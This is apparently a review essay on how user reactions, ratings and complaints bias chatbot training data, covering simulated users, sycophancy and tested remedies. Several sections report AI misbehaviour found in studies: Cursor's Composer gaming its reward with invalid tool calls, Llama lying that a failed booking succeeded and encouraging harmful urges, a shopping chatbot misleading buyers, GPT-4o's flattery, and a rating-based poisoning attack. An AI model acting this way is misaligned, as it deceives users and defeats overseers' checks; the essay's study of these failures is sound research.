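Model judges can also miss problems that a user would have noticed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared answers revised with and without the user's feedback. The revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem more often, but model judges frequently preferred the worse revisions. Presumably the request didn't show what the user had found missing. Silent failures are therefore well documented, but nobody has a reliable count of them.

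### Who gets the credit for a repair?

In the invented example, suppose that 20 of the 30 users who complain or reword then get a good answer. With the 60 who succeeded at once, 80 conversations end well. A developer who scores each conversation by its ending will record a success rate of 80%, although the chatbot got only 60% right on the first attempt. If the developer also assumes that the ten users who left were satisfied, the rate will be 90%.

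The 80% is a fair measure of what people can achieve with the chatbot, but it overstates how well the chatbot handles a first request, because 20 of the 80 points depended on extra work by the users. In the translator's log, the third formula counts as a success for the model, even though the model produced it only after she named the column.

One student in the MonitrLLM pilot described a similar case. When the student gave ChatGPT a link for a bibliography entry, it sometimes invented the wrong source, then fixed the entry once the student supplied the correct title. Someone who sampled only the last answer in such a conversation would see a correct entry, but not that the user had supplied the title.

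In the Claude.ai data collected by Shao and colleagues, users tried a repair in about a quarter of all conversations, and the friction ended productively in 61.8% of those. The credit bias could therefore affect roughly 15% of all conversations. But productive friction can mean only that the user understood the problem better, and the model still contributed to the successful answers, so the size of the bias is an inference. Researchers could measure it by running users' first and last prompts on the same model in fresh conversations, much as Jahani and colleagues replayed prompts on two image generators.

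The effect on training data depends on which prompt the developer pairs with the successful answer. If the translator's third formula stays with the full conversation, the example correctly shows the model using column B after she mentioned it. But if the developer pairs that formula with the translator's first request, the model is rewarded for a guess that happened to match her sheet. Methods that train on the original request therefore need to exclude answers that depend on information the user supplied later.

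### Whose feedback gets counted?

Ratings can make the same chatbot look much worse than a count of complaints does. Suppose that all eight complainers in the invented example click thumbs-down, while four of the 60 people whose first answer worked click thumbs-up. Dividing complaints by requests gives a failure rate of 8%, and averaging the ratings gives 67%, but the true rate is 40%. The complaint-based estimate is too low because most dissatisfied users said nothing, and the ratings-based estimate is too high because satisfied users were less likely to rate than dissatisfied ones.

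Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system in which feedback suggested a quality of 34%, against an estimated true quality of 83%. Simple arithmetic shows what could produce such a gap. If q is the share of users who are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are k times as likely to leave a rating, the share of ratings that are positive is

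q / (q + k(1 − q))

With q at 0.83, this comes to 0.34 when k is about 9.5. An annoyed user could plausibly be nine or ten times as likely to click a button as a contented one, but the value of 0.83 is itself an estimate from an earlier publication about the same correction method.

In their own test, the researchers took a public dataset with quality scores from GPT-4 and simulated users who rated some topics and some kinds of answer more often than others. The plain average of the ratings differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 points. The researchers chose the strength of the bias, so the test shows how much it could distort the average, not how strong it is in a real product.

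Whether feedback looks too positive or too negative also depends on how a company asks for it. The students in the MonitrLLM pilot had to rate every conversation they submitted, and their average rating seemed too high. If a product offers only a heart button, like the one Han and colleagues used as a signal, dissatisfied users have no button for negative feedback.

Some tasks produce more feedback than others. In the study by Potts and Sudhof, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and often know enough to object. Creative writing was more closely associated with answers that missed the user's goal without either side mentioning it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* points out that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat. A developer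 who pools these signals will have far more evidence about code and factual questions than about creative writing.

People also differ in how readily they complain. If every complaint becomes one label, a user who objects 50 times contributes 50 labels, while a user who rewords the prompt without complaining may contribute none. Users' habits also differ between countries. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that Nigerian participants asked questions in 4.3% of their messages to a chatbot, compared with 9.8% for participants overall. A system that treats questions as requests for missing information would record fewer such requests from them.

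Anthropic's rule against abuse could slightly reduce the share of feedback from the angriest users. Researchers have measured large differences between tasks and some between groups of people. The effect of these differences on a trained model is inferred, because no one appears to have published a count of how a company's training labels are divided among its users.

### Do poor prompts lead to complaints?

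Vague prompts are more likely to get bad answers, so one might expect complaints to follow vague prompts and praise to follow clear ones. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing 1,000 user messages that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. They scored the messages for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity, creativity and relevance to a real-world task, with higher scores being better.

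| What followed the message | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.181 | 0.331 |
| A complaint | 0.231 | 0.317 |
| Anything (random sample) | 0.311 | 0.314 |

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, messages that led to complaints scored below average, but those that led to praise scored even lower. When Liu and colleagues read the praised messages, they found many attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Users praised the model for going along with a harmful request in order to get it to continue. A developer who treated this praise as a sign of a good answer would collect harmful answers as good examples.

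In WildChat, the three averages were nearly the same. The praised messages averaged slightly higher only because of creativity, on which they scored 0.546 and the random sample scored 0.236. Without creativity, the praised messages would average 0.295 and the random sample 0.327. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildChat users may have been praising good answers to concrete, challenging prompts. The specificity scores don't support the "concrete" part, since the praised messages scored 0.168 and the random sample 0.242. It seems at least as likely that people who ask for stories and other creative work say thank you more often.

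Refusals do not explain the complaints. They made up less than 3% of answers in both collections and were about as common before praise as before complaints.

The comparison has weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini identified the praise and complaints, and it misses most feedback. The scores also covered messages from the middle of conversations, where a clear request like "make it shorter" would get a low mark for specificity. Even so, the results are enough to reject a simple rule that complaints come from bad prompts and praise from good ones. Both kinds of feedback followed weaker prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many users were testing models, while feedback had no clear link to prompt quality in WildChat, which reflects everyday use.

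A change in users' skill could therefore look like a change in the model. If the translator and many others learn to name their columns, complaints may fall even though the chatbot has not improved. This part of the mechanism is inferred, because no study has yet followed the same users to see whether their feedback changes as their prompts improve.

### Prompts written for an older model

Logs record what people asked of the model they were using, so the data used to train the next model may contain instructions that users wrote twice because the old model overlooked them. The data will also lack requests that users stopped making because the old model handled them badly, like the harder tasks that the frustrated student gave up on. The missing requests may be the more serious problem, since a developer can find and remove repeated instructions but has no record of what users didn't ask.

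Prompts change over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) divided opening messages from WildChat into 12 periods between April 2023 and May 2024. It compared the periods using MAUVE, a measure of similarity between two collections of text, where 1 is the most similar. Random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other, while prompts from different periods averaged 0.54.

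The researchers then trained small models on the prompts and the OpenAI models' answers. Some received only data from earlier periods, and others received data up to the period of the test. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models with older data lost 44% of the comparisons, won 37% and tied most of the others. The disadvantage tended to grow with the age of the data. (The paper's headline figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons lost across this test and two others, which covered different user groups and places. It does not mean that quality fell by 73%.)

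That is a modest disadvantage, and the prompts may not account for all of it. The later training data could also have included answers from newer OpenAI models, which would have helped even if users had kept asking for the same things.

Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts from different periods to see how the prompts had changed. Later prompts were generally longer and had more explicit requirements, which the researchers suggest may reflect users' changing expectations. For example, an early prompt asked for sentences with the word "impartial", while a later one gave detailed instructions, including structure and formatting, for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

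The cause of the measured drift has not been established. Users may well have learned to write this way, but new people with different tasks also joined during the year, and anyone can copy a popular template without having learned from a failure. Jahani and colleagues' experiment with image generators provides better evidence that people write differently for different models, because it assigned the models at random.

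### Why comparing two answers helps

Paid comparisons avoid part of the problem because both answers respond to the same prompt. The standard way to train a reward model on them uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b for prompt x:

P(a over b given x) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

Here r is the score of an answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 0.73.

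Now suppose the same request arrives in capitals with an insult, and this lowers the score of every answer by 3. The scores become −1 and −2. The difference is still 1, so the probability is still 0.73. In general, if a prompt adds the same amount c(x) to both scores, it cancels:

(r(x,a) + c(x)) − (r(x,b) + c(x)) = r(x,a) − r(x,b)

An angry tone can affect paired data only if it changes which prompts the developer samples or which answer people prefer. If a filter removes every message with an insult, annotators will never compare answers to those messages. And an annotator who reads "WRONG AGAIN" may prefer a reply that begins with an apology, though the same apology would seem odd after a calm request. This preference raises the score of only one answer, so it doesn't cancel out when the two are compared.

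A logged reaction normally applies to one answer, with no second answer to the same prompt for comparison. Suppose a reward model predicts the chance of a positive reaction as σ(r(x,a)). An answer with a score of 2 has a 0.88 chance of a positive reaction. If the user's anger lowers the score by 3, that chance falls to 0.27, although the answer is the same.

A reward model could in principle learn to predict low ratings after angry prompts and still rank the possible answers correctly. This is difficult to learn from logs because most prompts appear only once and the answers to angry prompts differ from the answers to other prompts. For example, if most apologies follow angry messages, it is hard to tell whether the apology or the user's existing mood caused a low rating.

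Han and colleagues tested how much worse a reward model gets when it is trained without paired answers. They trained one model on a public set of comparisons and another on single answers from the same set, each labelled good or bad. The second model ranked answers less accurately, but the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples. This suggests that more data may largely make up for missing pairs, but it doesn't show that more data would remove the effect of users' moods, because the labels came from a dataset of comparisons and not from annoyed users reacting to one answer.

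c(x) also doesn't cancel when developers compare scores across prompts, for instance to select the best answers in a large collection for further training. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that adding c(x) to the scores leaves the rankings within each prompt unchanged but can change which answers are selected. Bradley-Terry training uses only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't constrain c(x).

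Removing the prompt's effect on scores can make the selection worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the average score of other answers to the same prompt, then kept the top 30% of answers. With all six of the main reward models they tested, the selected answers became less helpful, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts had received better answers than others, and the subtraction discarded that information. Those ratings came from annotators; in users' reactions, the prompt's effect would mix real differences in quality with differences in mood, which are harder to separate.

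### Can simulated users fill the gap?

If real users stay silent, a developer could have a language model play the user and react to every answer. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how realistic such simulated users are. In the study, 146 people used chatbots to plan trips, meals, gifts and ways to learn a skill, and GPT models simulated users with similar tasks.

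| Share of conversations | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Neutral in tone | 0.2% | 95.2% |
| Only positive feedback | 99.6% | 25.1% |
| Only negative feedback | 0% | 2.0% |
| No feedback | 0.3% | 71.7% |

The labels apply to whole conversations, so the 4.7% is a share of people's conversations, not of their messages. It is close to the 5.6% of Claude.ai conversations that Shao and colleagues counted as polite. The simulated users also wrote nearly five times as much per message as people did, and they promised to follow the advice in 96% of conversations, compared with 14% for people. Feedback from these simulated users would have shown almost constant approval where people had stayed silent.

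Comparisons of single messages show smaller gaps. *Lost in Simulation* found words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of real users'. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 49.0% of messages from users simulated by GPT-4o were polite, compared with 15.3% of messages from people. The simulated users in that study also gave all the relevant information at the start and never expressed real frustration. Most of them made the task easier for the AI system, which completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

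*Lost in Simulation* reports that instructing a simulator to be less polite narrowed some of the gaps. But a blunt tone would not make the simulator object to the same answers a real person would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user had said, and compared the user's real reply with a simulated one.

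When real users replied, they objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna objected after 27.1% of each. Claude Opus 5.5 objected more often after challenges than after endorsements, as real users did, but it objected far too often after both (43.4% and 23.6%). Simulated users can therefore be too quick to object as well as too polite.

Whether GPT-6 Luna objected when simulating a user depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a user's mistaken claim, the simulated user objected 58.1% of the time and the real user 12.2%. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole because the hole evaporates first. The assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross. The real user then restated the argument. The simulated user was supposed to defend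 the same argument but instead explained what was wrong with it.

Another model labeled which claims were mistaken, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large enough to matter for both kinds of data. Real users seldom report an error that agrees with them, so these errors usually look like successes in the logs. Simulated users may catch them, which makes simulated users useful for checking facts, but their complaints are not evidence that real users would have been dissatisfied.

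## What wrong lessons can a model learn from users' reactions?

Training on users' reactions makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that drew good reactions. These are often correct. But a user may also have no complaint because she can't see the error, because the answer flatters her, or because it puts off the part of the task that might fail. If a formula misses two of the translator's March hours and she doesn't notice, she will react as she would to a correct formula, and a developer who relies only on her reaction will reward both equally.

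### How training magnifies a small preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how two ways of using a reward model affect agreement with users' false beliefs. In the simpler one, best-of-N, the model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. As an invented example, suppose one answer in ten agrees with the user's mistake, and the reward model always scores agreement highest. The user's chance of getting an agreeing answer is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 10% with one answer, 41% with five and 88% with twenty. The model itself hasn't changed, but the reward model's preference has more effect when there are more answers to choose from.

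The second way, RLHF, changes the model. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds of answer a over answer b by

exp((r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β)

where r is the score of an answer to prompt x, and a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose agreeing answers score one point more than corrections and β is 0.5. The odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so a model that agreed 10% of the time would now agree 45% of the time. Halving β would raise this to 86%. The formula favours correct answers just as strongly when users recognise and reward them.

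### Rewarding a chatbot for getting a reply

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of different reactions. It used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, Meta's chatbot for casual conversation, and as many from users. The researchers trained small models to predict whether a BlenderBot message would get a certain reaction, such as any reply at all, a long reply or a joyful one. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate messages at each turn, and one of the small models picked the one it rated most likely to get that reaction. BlenderBot itself stayed the same, so this was best-of-N with N = 20.

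Paid raters compared the chosen messages with the original chatbot's. GPT-3.5 checked them for faults, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| Reaction used to pick messages | Lead over original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | n/a | 17.0% | 9.0% |
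| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any reply produced the most controversial messages, perhaps because provoking people often gets a reply. The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 messages per version. With so few, the rise from 17% to 24.5% could be due to chance, but the gap between 24.5% and 8.5% is too large for that.

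A model can also learn both good and bad habits from the same signal. Raters most liked the messages chosen to draw long replies from users, but more of those messages were unfriendly. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a user's long reply may be a tirade, and that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects.

These signals would give badly wrong ratings in the translator's conversation. She replied "WRONG AGAIN. THE DATES ARE IN COLUMN B!!" to the faulty second formula, so the first signal would rate that formula as good. She wrote nothing after the third formula, so the same signal would rate it as bad. The joy signal would correctly rate the second formula as bad, but it would rate the third as bad too.

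### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them. In one example from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and it began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

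The update combined several changes, including to ChatGPT's memory and its use of feedback. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in its early assessment, OpenAI wrote that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also wrote that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI published no test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

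Users' reactions then helped the update pass its final checks. The small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it chose to rely on the users' reactions. Users' approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because a sycophantic model has learned to seek that approval.

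In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. It also gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some users.

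Long-term satisfaction will help only if the company measures it well. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that testers of the flattering version were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI's chief executive said that the version the company restored was also sycophantic. When the less flattering GPT-5 replaced that version in August 2025, some users complained that GPT-5 was colder.

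This is the clearest public case of ordinary users' reactions contributing to a fault in a major product. Those reactions were ratings, though, so the case provides no evidence about what a model learns from insults or prompts typed in capitals.

### Avoiding a bad score without doing the work

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned two ways to avoid a penalty while the company was training it on users' reactions. One was to make invalid calls to the tools it uses for tasks such as reading a file or running a command. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor originally discarded training examples with an invalid call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, where a real attempt could lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as bad.

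Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. A question is sometimes the best response, and the translator's chatbot should have asked where her dates were. But under Cursor's reward, asking was never worse than editing, even when the request was clear, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply if the company hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

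Developers who clean their data by deleting abusive conversations would create an incentive similar to the one behind Composer's broken calls. If an answer is so bad that users swear at it, deleting the conversation also deletes the penalty for the answer. Whether this would make such answers more common is untested.

### Deceiving the users who reward it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. In most tasks, the same model played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers used KTO, which needs only good and bad labels, to train Llama on the best-rated and worst-rated ones.

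In one task, Llama had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error, and they tended to give a bad rating when Llama mentioned it. After training, Llama often told users the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, Llama stopped lying about the booking but still steered users away from booking.

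In another task, users described a harmful urge, such as a temptation to take drugs, and some rewarded Llama for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users did so, Llama learned to encourage those users while still giving the others suitable advice.

Even a small minority can matter. Suppose encouragement earns +1 from the 2% and −1 from everyone else, and sensible advice earns the reverse. Giving everyone sensible advice earns an average of 0.96, while encouraging the 2% and giving everyone else sensible advice earns 1. The gain is small, but a model can get it without losing reward from other users if the conversation contains clues about which kind of user is writing. In the experiment, the clues were descriptions of the user's character.

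Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. When 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also learned harmful behaviour in these tasks.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. If angry users rewarded a behaviour that calm users didn't, a model could learn to use it only with angry users, since an insult would be at least as easy to detect as a gullible personality.

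### Planting a false claim with ratings

A user can also teach a model something false on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who has only the text box and rating buttons that any user has. The attacker can't write the model's answers, but can get it to produce a false claim some of the time and reward it when it does.

The researchers trained Zephyr, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the attacker. In multiple-choice tests, the share of answers that endorsed a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to as much as 65%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so the test would not have revealed the attack.

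Adding ordinary feedback gave little protection. In a test with false financial news, training on 100 of the attacker's examples and 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false claim from 34% to 73%. The number of attacker's examples mattered more than their share of the data.

The effect on open-ended questions depended on what the attacker tried to teach the model. After training, Zephyr wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions to programming tasks. But it repeated an invented fact in only 16% of its answers, even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 training examples. Strengthening a habit that a model already has seems easier than teaching it a new fact. The attack was also much weaker with direct preference optimisation. A company could make the attack harder by limiting how many of each person's ratings it uses.

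Ordinary users could have a similar effect without intending to. If many of them reward the same bad habit, their ratings reinforce it, while random rating mistakes tend to cancel out.

A model that learns from each user separately needs far fewer examples. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on messages from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. In another test, the simulated user's taste reversed, and the model quickly dropped its old habit and followed the new taste. The researchers warn that users' messages may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that the method can't by itself distinguish helpful feedback from hostile manipulation.

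### Could training make insults work?

Hostile prompting would reinforce itself only if training on logs made a model respond better to an insulting message than to a calm one with the same content. No published experiment appears to test this, but parts of the argument can be checked against existing evidence.

Hostile messages would have to reach the training data to affect what a model learns. They appear in only about 0.9% of conversations on Claude.ai, and filters may remove some of them. Rarity alone wouldn't prevent an effect, since the planted financial news also made up about 1% of the data. But those examples all promoted similar claims, whereas insults appear with many kinds of requests and answers.

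The insult would also have to be in the prompt when the model learns from the reply to it. Many methods leave out the complaint, so the model learns to avoid the original failure, which helps polite and rude users equally.

In longer conversations, an insult can become part of the prompt for the next answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the last five messages, so the translator's outburst would be in the prompt for the third formula. But their method learns from an answer only if the user writes again. She didn't, so the method would learn nothing from the successful formula, even though shouting seemed to have worked. If the formula had failed and she had complained again, the method would have learned from it.

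Finally, good answers would have to outscore bad ones by more after an insult than after a calm message. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a careful repair or a quick guess, and β is 1. If the repair scores one point more than the guess whatever the user's tone, training raises its probability to 73% in both cases. If the gap is two points after an insult, the probability there rises to 88%, so insults get careful repairs more often than calm messages do.

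That could happen if angry users judge a second failure especially harshly. But they might instead reject every answer, good or bad. The advantage would then shrink, and the model would learn less about helping angry users than about helping calm ones.

The indirect evidence gives users no reason to think that their swearing trains models to try harder, though it doesn't rule out a small effect, or one in newer models. In Searchable's data, profane complaints led to a solution less often than calm corrections, though the profane users may have had harder problems. In tests, insults also didn't consistently improve the accuracy of models already developed with human feedback. Abuse reduced Llama 2's accuracy far more after fine-tuning than before, possibly because the fine-tuned model refused some questions.

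### Could training reward an apology in place of a fix?

This is more plausible, because models already apologise without fixing the problem, and training would only have to strengthen the habit. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* found that 85% of replies to a user's disagreement validated the user in some way. Replies with an apology still kept the original claim about 59% of the time, compared with 68.1% for replies without one, so an apology was a weak sign that the model had changed its position.

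Zeng and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may teach a model to offer a short apology "as appeasement rather than a fix". They didn't train a model to test this, and they note that a test would take a controlled experiment. They can be right only if whoever supplies the reward sometimes prefers an empty apology to a plain correction, or can't tell that the problem remains.

People care about how a chatbot apologises. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, 2025), 162 participants compared apologies for three kinds of error. They generally preferred apologies that explained the error. For a biased answer, they preferred ones that acknowledged its emotional impact, and for a made-up answer they had no clear preference. But every response also resolved the problem, so the study can't show whether anyone would accept an apology alone.

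Zeng and colleagues found that hostile messages were more common after the model apologised, even allowing for earlier hostility in the conversation. If apologies cause some of that hostility, a developer who penalises answers that draw hostile replies would train the model to apologise less.

Comparing whole models gives the opposite impression. Across 24 models, those that apologised more drew less hostility after their answers (correlation −0.47), probably because better-trained models both apologise more and frustrate people less. A developer who looked only at this comparison could wrongly conclude that more apologies would calm users.

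Other signals could reward apologies directly. In the students' ChatGPT histories, weeks with more apologies tended to precede weeks of heavier use. A company that rewards return visits might therefore end up rewarding apologies too, even if they didn't cause the visits. Paid annotators who read an angry message might also favour an apologetic reply. The lesson a model learns depends on which signals the developer uses and how much weight it gives each one.

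Current models could have learned to apologise from human writing, in which people often apologise when someone shouts at them, or from developers' example answers. Their apologies therefore don't show that they learned this from users' reactions. To show that, researchers would have to compare a model before and after training on those reactions, and find that it apologises more but corrects no more errors. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

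## Which remedies have been tested?

Researchers have tried training models to cope with the way people write to chatbots, making it easier for users to explain what went wrong, and correcting the feedback before training on it. Most of these studies were small or used data in which the researchers had created the bias themselves.

### Training on varied styles

Companies often build customer-service chatbots from old chats between customers and human agents. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) checked at Amazon whether customers write to chatbots the same way they write to human agents. A Claude model scored messages from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness, 5.3% higher on grammar and 1.4% higher on variety of vocabulary than messages to chatbots. The two sets of messages did not differ significantly in clarity, emotion or amount of information.

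The researchers then tested whether this difference in style affects intent recognition, in which a model reads a customer's first message and picks its purpose from a fixed list. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 13,000 messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. They also had Claude rewrite the training messages in a terse style and a formal one without changing the meaning. In the paper's example, a polite request for help with a trip to Paris becomes "paris next month. flights hotels?"

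| Set-up | Accuracy compared with training on the original messages |
|---|---|
| Training on original, terse and formal messages together | +2.9% |
| Training on formal messages only | −1.8% |
| Training on terse messages only | −2.6% |
| Training on original messages, but rewriting customers' messages at the time of use | −1.9% |

These are relative changes. The data are private, and the paper doesn't give the underlying accuracy. If the original model was right 80% of the time, the gain would be about 31 more correct answers out of 1,357.

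Training the model on messages rewritten to be terse lowered its accuracy on terse customers. Zhang and Yu suggest that the range of styles was too narrow to prepare the model for the variety of real messages. Another possible reason, based on their style scores, is that the rewrites exaggerated how customers write to chatbots. Real messages to chatbots scored about 5% lower on grammar and about 1% lower on vocabulary than messages to human agents, but the terse rewrites scored 15.8% and 12.8% lower.

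Variety may not explain the whole gain from the combined set either. That set also contained more examples, and the researchers did not compare it with an equally large set in a single style. Most of its messages seem to have been formal, since its average politeness was 44.5% above the original, while an equal mix of the three styles would have been only about 16% above.

For the last row of the table, Claude rewrote low-scoring messages to resemble the ones customers send to human agents. The researchers suspect that this removed subtle clues about what the customer wanted. Hidden rewriting caused a similar problem in the image experiment.

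The results are a reason to keep blunt and ungrammatical messages in training data. They don't show that varied styles would improve a chatbot's answers, because answering a request takes more than recognising it.

### Helping users explain the problem

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what stops them from giving chatbots useful feedback. One participant usually yells at the chatbot three or four times before starting a new chat. The researchers identified four barriers:

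- The chatbot loses track of the goal, so users restart or give up.
- Checking an answer takes too much work, so users accept it unverified.
- Users can't put into words what is wrong.
- Users give too little detail, for example by just asking again.

The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, which adds tools to a chat window like ChatGPT's. Users can highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, or compare two answers side by side. The software can also ask questions about a vague complaint and suggest improvements to a message before the user sends it. Twenty people each completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT.

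| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that refers to the user's goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that says what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly worded feedback | 78% | 85% |
| Average length of feedback, in characters | 242 | 585 |
| Users' rating of the final text, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Users' rating of their productivity, out of 5 | 3.63 | 3.65 |

The differences in clarity and in the two ratings were not significant. Some of the extra length may come from FeedbackGPT itself, which copied each highlighted passage into the message along with the comment.

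Users therefore gave more specific feedback without getting noticeably better text. Nine of the 20 felt the burden of providing the right feedback was still on them. The extra detail could be more useful to the developer than to the user. Sharma and colleagues propose using it as preference data, but they did not train a model on it. The tools also don't help people who never comment. If only keen users adopt them, the data could depend even more on a vocal minority.

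### Correcting the data

Other measures leave the chat window alone and change what the developer collects or how much each record counts.

| Measure | Bias it addresses | Cost to users | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the outcome later | Approval of answers that turn out to be wrong | Time, and a lasting link between person and conversation | Works with simulated outcomes |
| Weight users or topics | Too much influence for those that produce the most feedback | For users, the company must track who wrote what | Small gain in clicks in a live product; larger gains in simulation |
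| Estimate who would have reacted | Silence counted as disapproval | No extra time | Works on simulated silence |
| Review silent conversations | Failures that nobody reports | Someone reads chats that users never flagged | Finds apparent failures; no training test |
| Write a second answer to the same prompt | Ratings that reflect the prompt or the user's mood | No extra time, but the company keeps the chat | Some training gains; no test of the effect on this bias |
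| Replay old prompts on a new model | Changes in users' prompts mistaken for changes in the model | No extra time, but the company keeps the chat | Mixed results on real ChatGPT conversations |

### Asking about the outcome later

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two chatbots to advise shoppers. A Llama model played the shopper and chose the better of two conversations. For one chatbot, it chose right after the purchase decision, while for the other it was first told whether the product met the shopper's needs. The chatbot trained on immediate choices learned to mislead. In one example, it told the shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

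In a study with 200 people, immediate ratings hardly differed, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate choices and 3.69 for the other chatbot. After people learned whether the product was suitable, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. Regret rates, based on whether buyers would return the product, were 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the other, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have chosen the worse one.

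The participants learned a clear outcome within minutes, but the translator might not find out that her total is wrong until a client queries the invoice. A company would have to contact her days later to learn the outcome, and the users who replied to such requests might not be typical. MonitrLLM avoids the delay by asking students about the outcome when they submit a conversation, but it misses errors they discover later.

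Asking users about the outcome, even immediately, can reveal more than their tone does. *What sentiment analysis can't see*, a study of 70,000 customer-support conversations, includes examples from 2026 of calm messages with the lowest possible rating. One customer wrote, "I didn't figure it out. I gave up", and the software labelled the tone neutral.

### Giving users and topics a fairer weight

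The phone maker OPPO has tried to reduce the influence of its most active users. Its Xiaobu Assistant suggests questions when a person opens it, and learns from which suggestions people tap. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InitGen*, sorted users into groups by activity and gave each group's records the weight

w = σ(average click rate − group's click rate) + 0.5

where σ is the function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the rates are in percent. A group with an average click rate gets a weight of 1. If the average is 1% and a very active group clicks 3% of the time, its weight is 0.62.

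The new system as a whole raised the click rate from 0.95% to 1.61% in a live test. The activity weight contributed little to this gain, raising the rate from 1.06% to 1.12%, mostly among less responsive users. Clicks on suggestions are also a weak measure of answer quality.

Users still have very unequal influence under this weighting. Each record's weight lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so someone with 50 records counts at least 16 times as much as someone with one. A stricter rule would divide each record's weight by the number of records from that user. No published study appears to have tested that rule on complaints about chatbot answers, and weighting cannot represent users who left no feedback.

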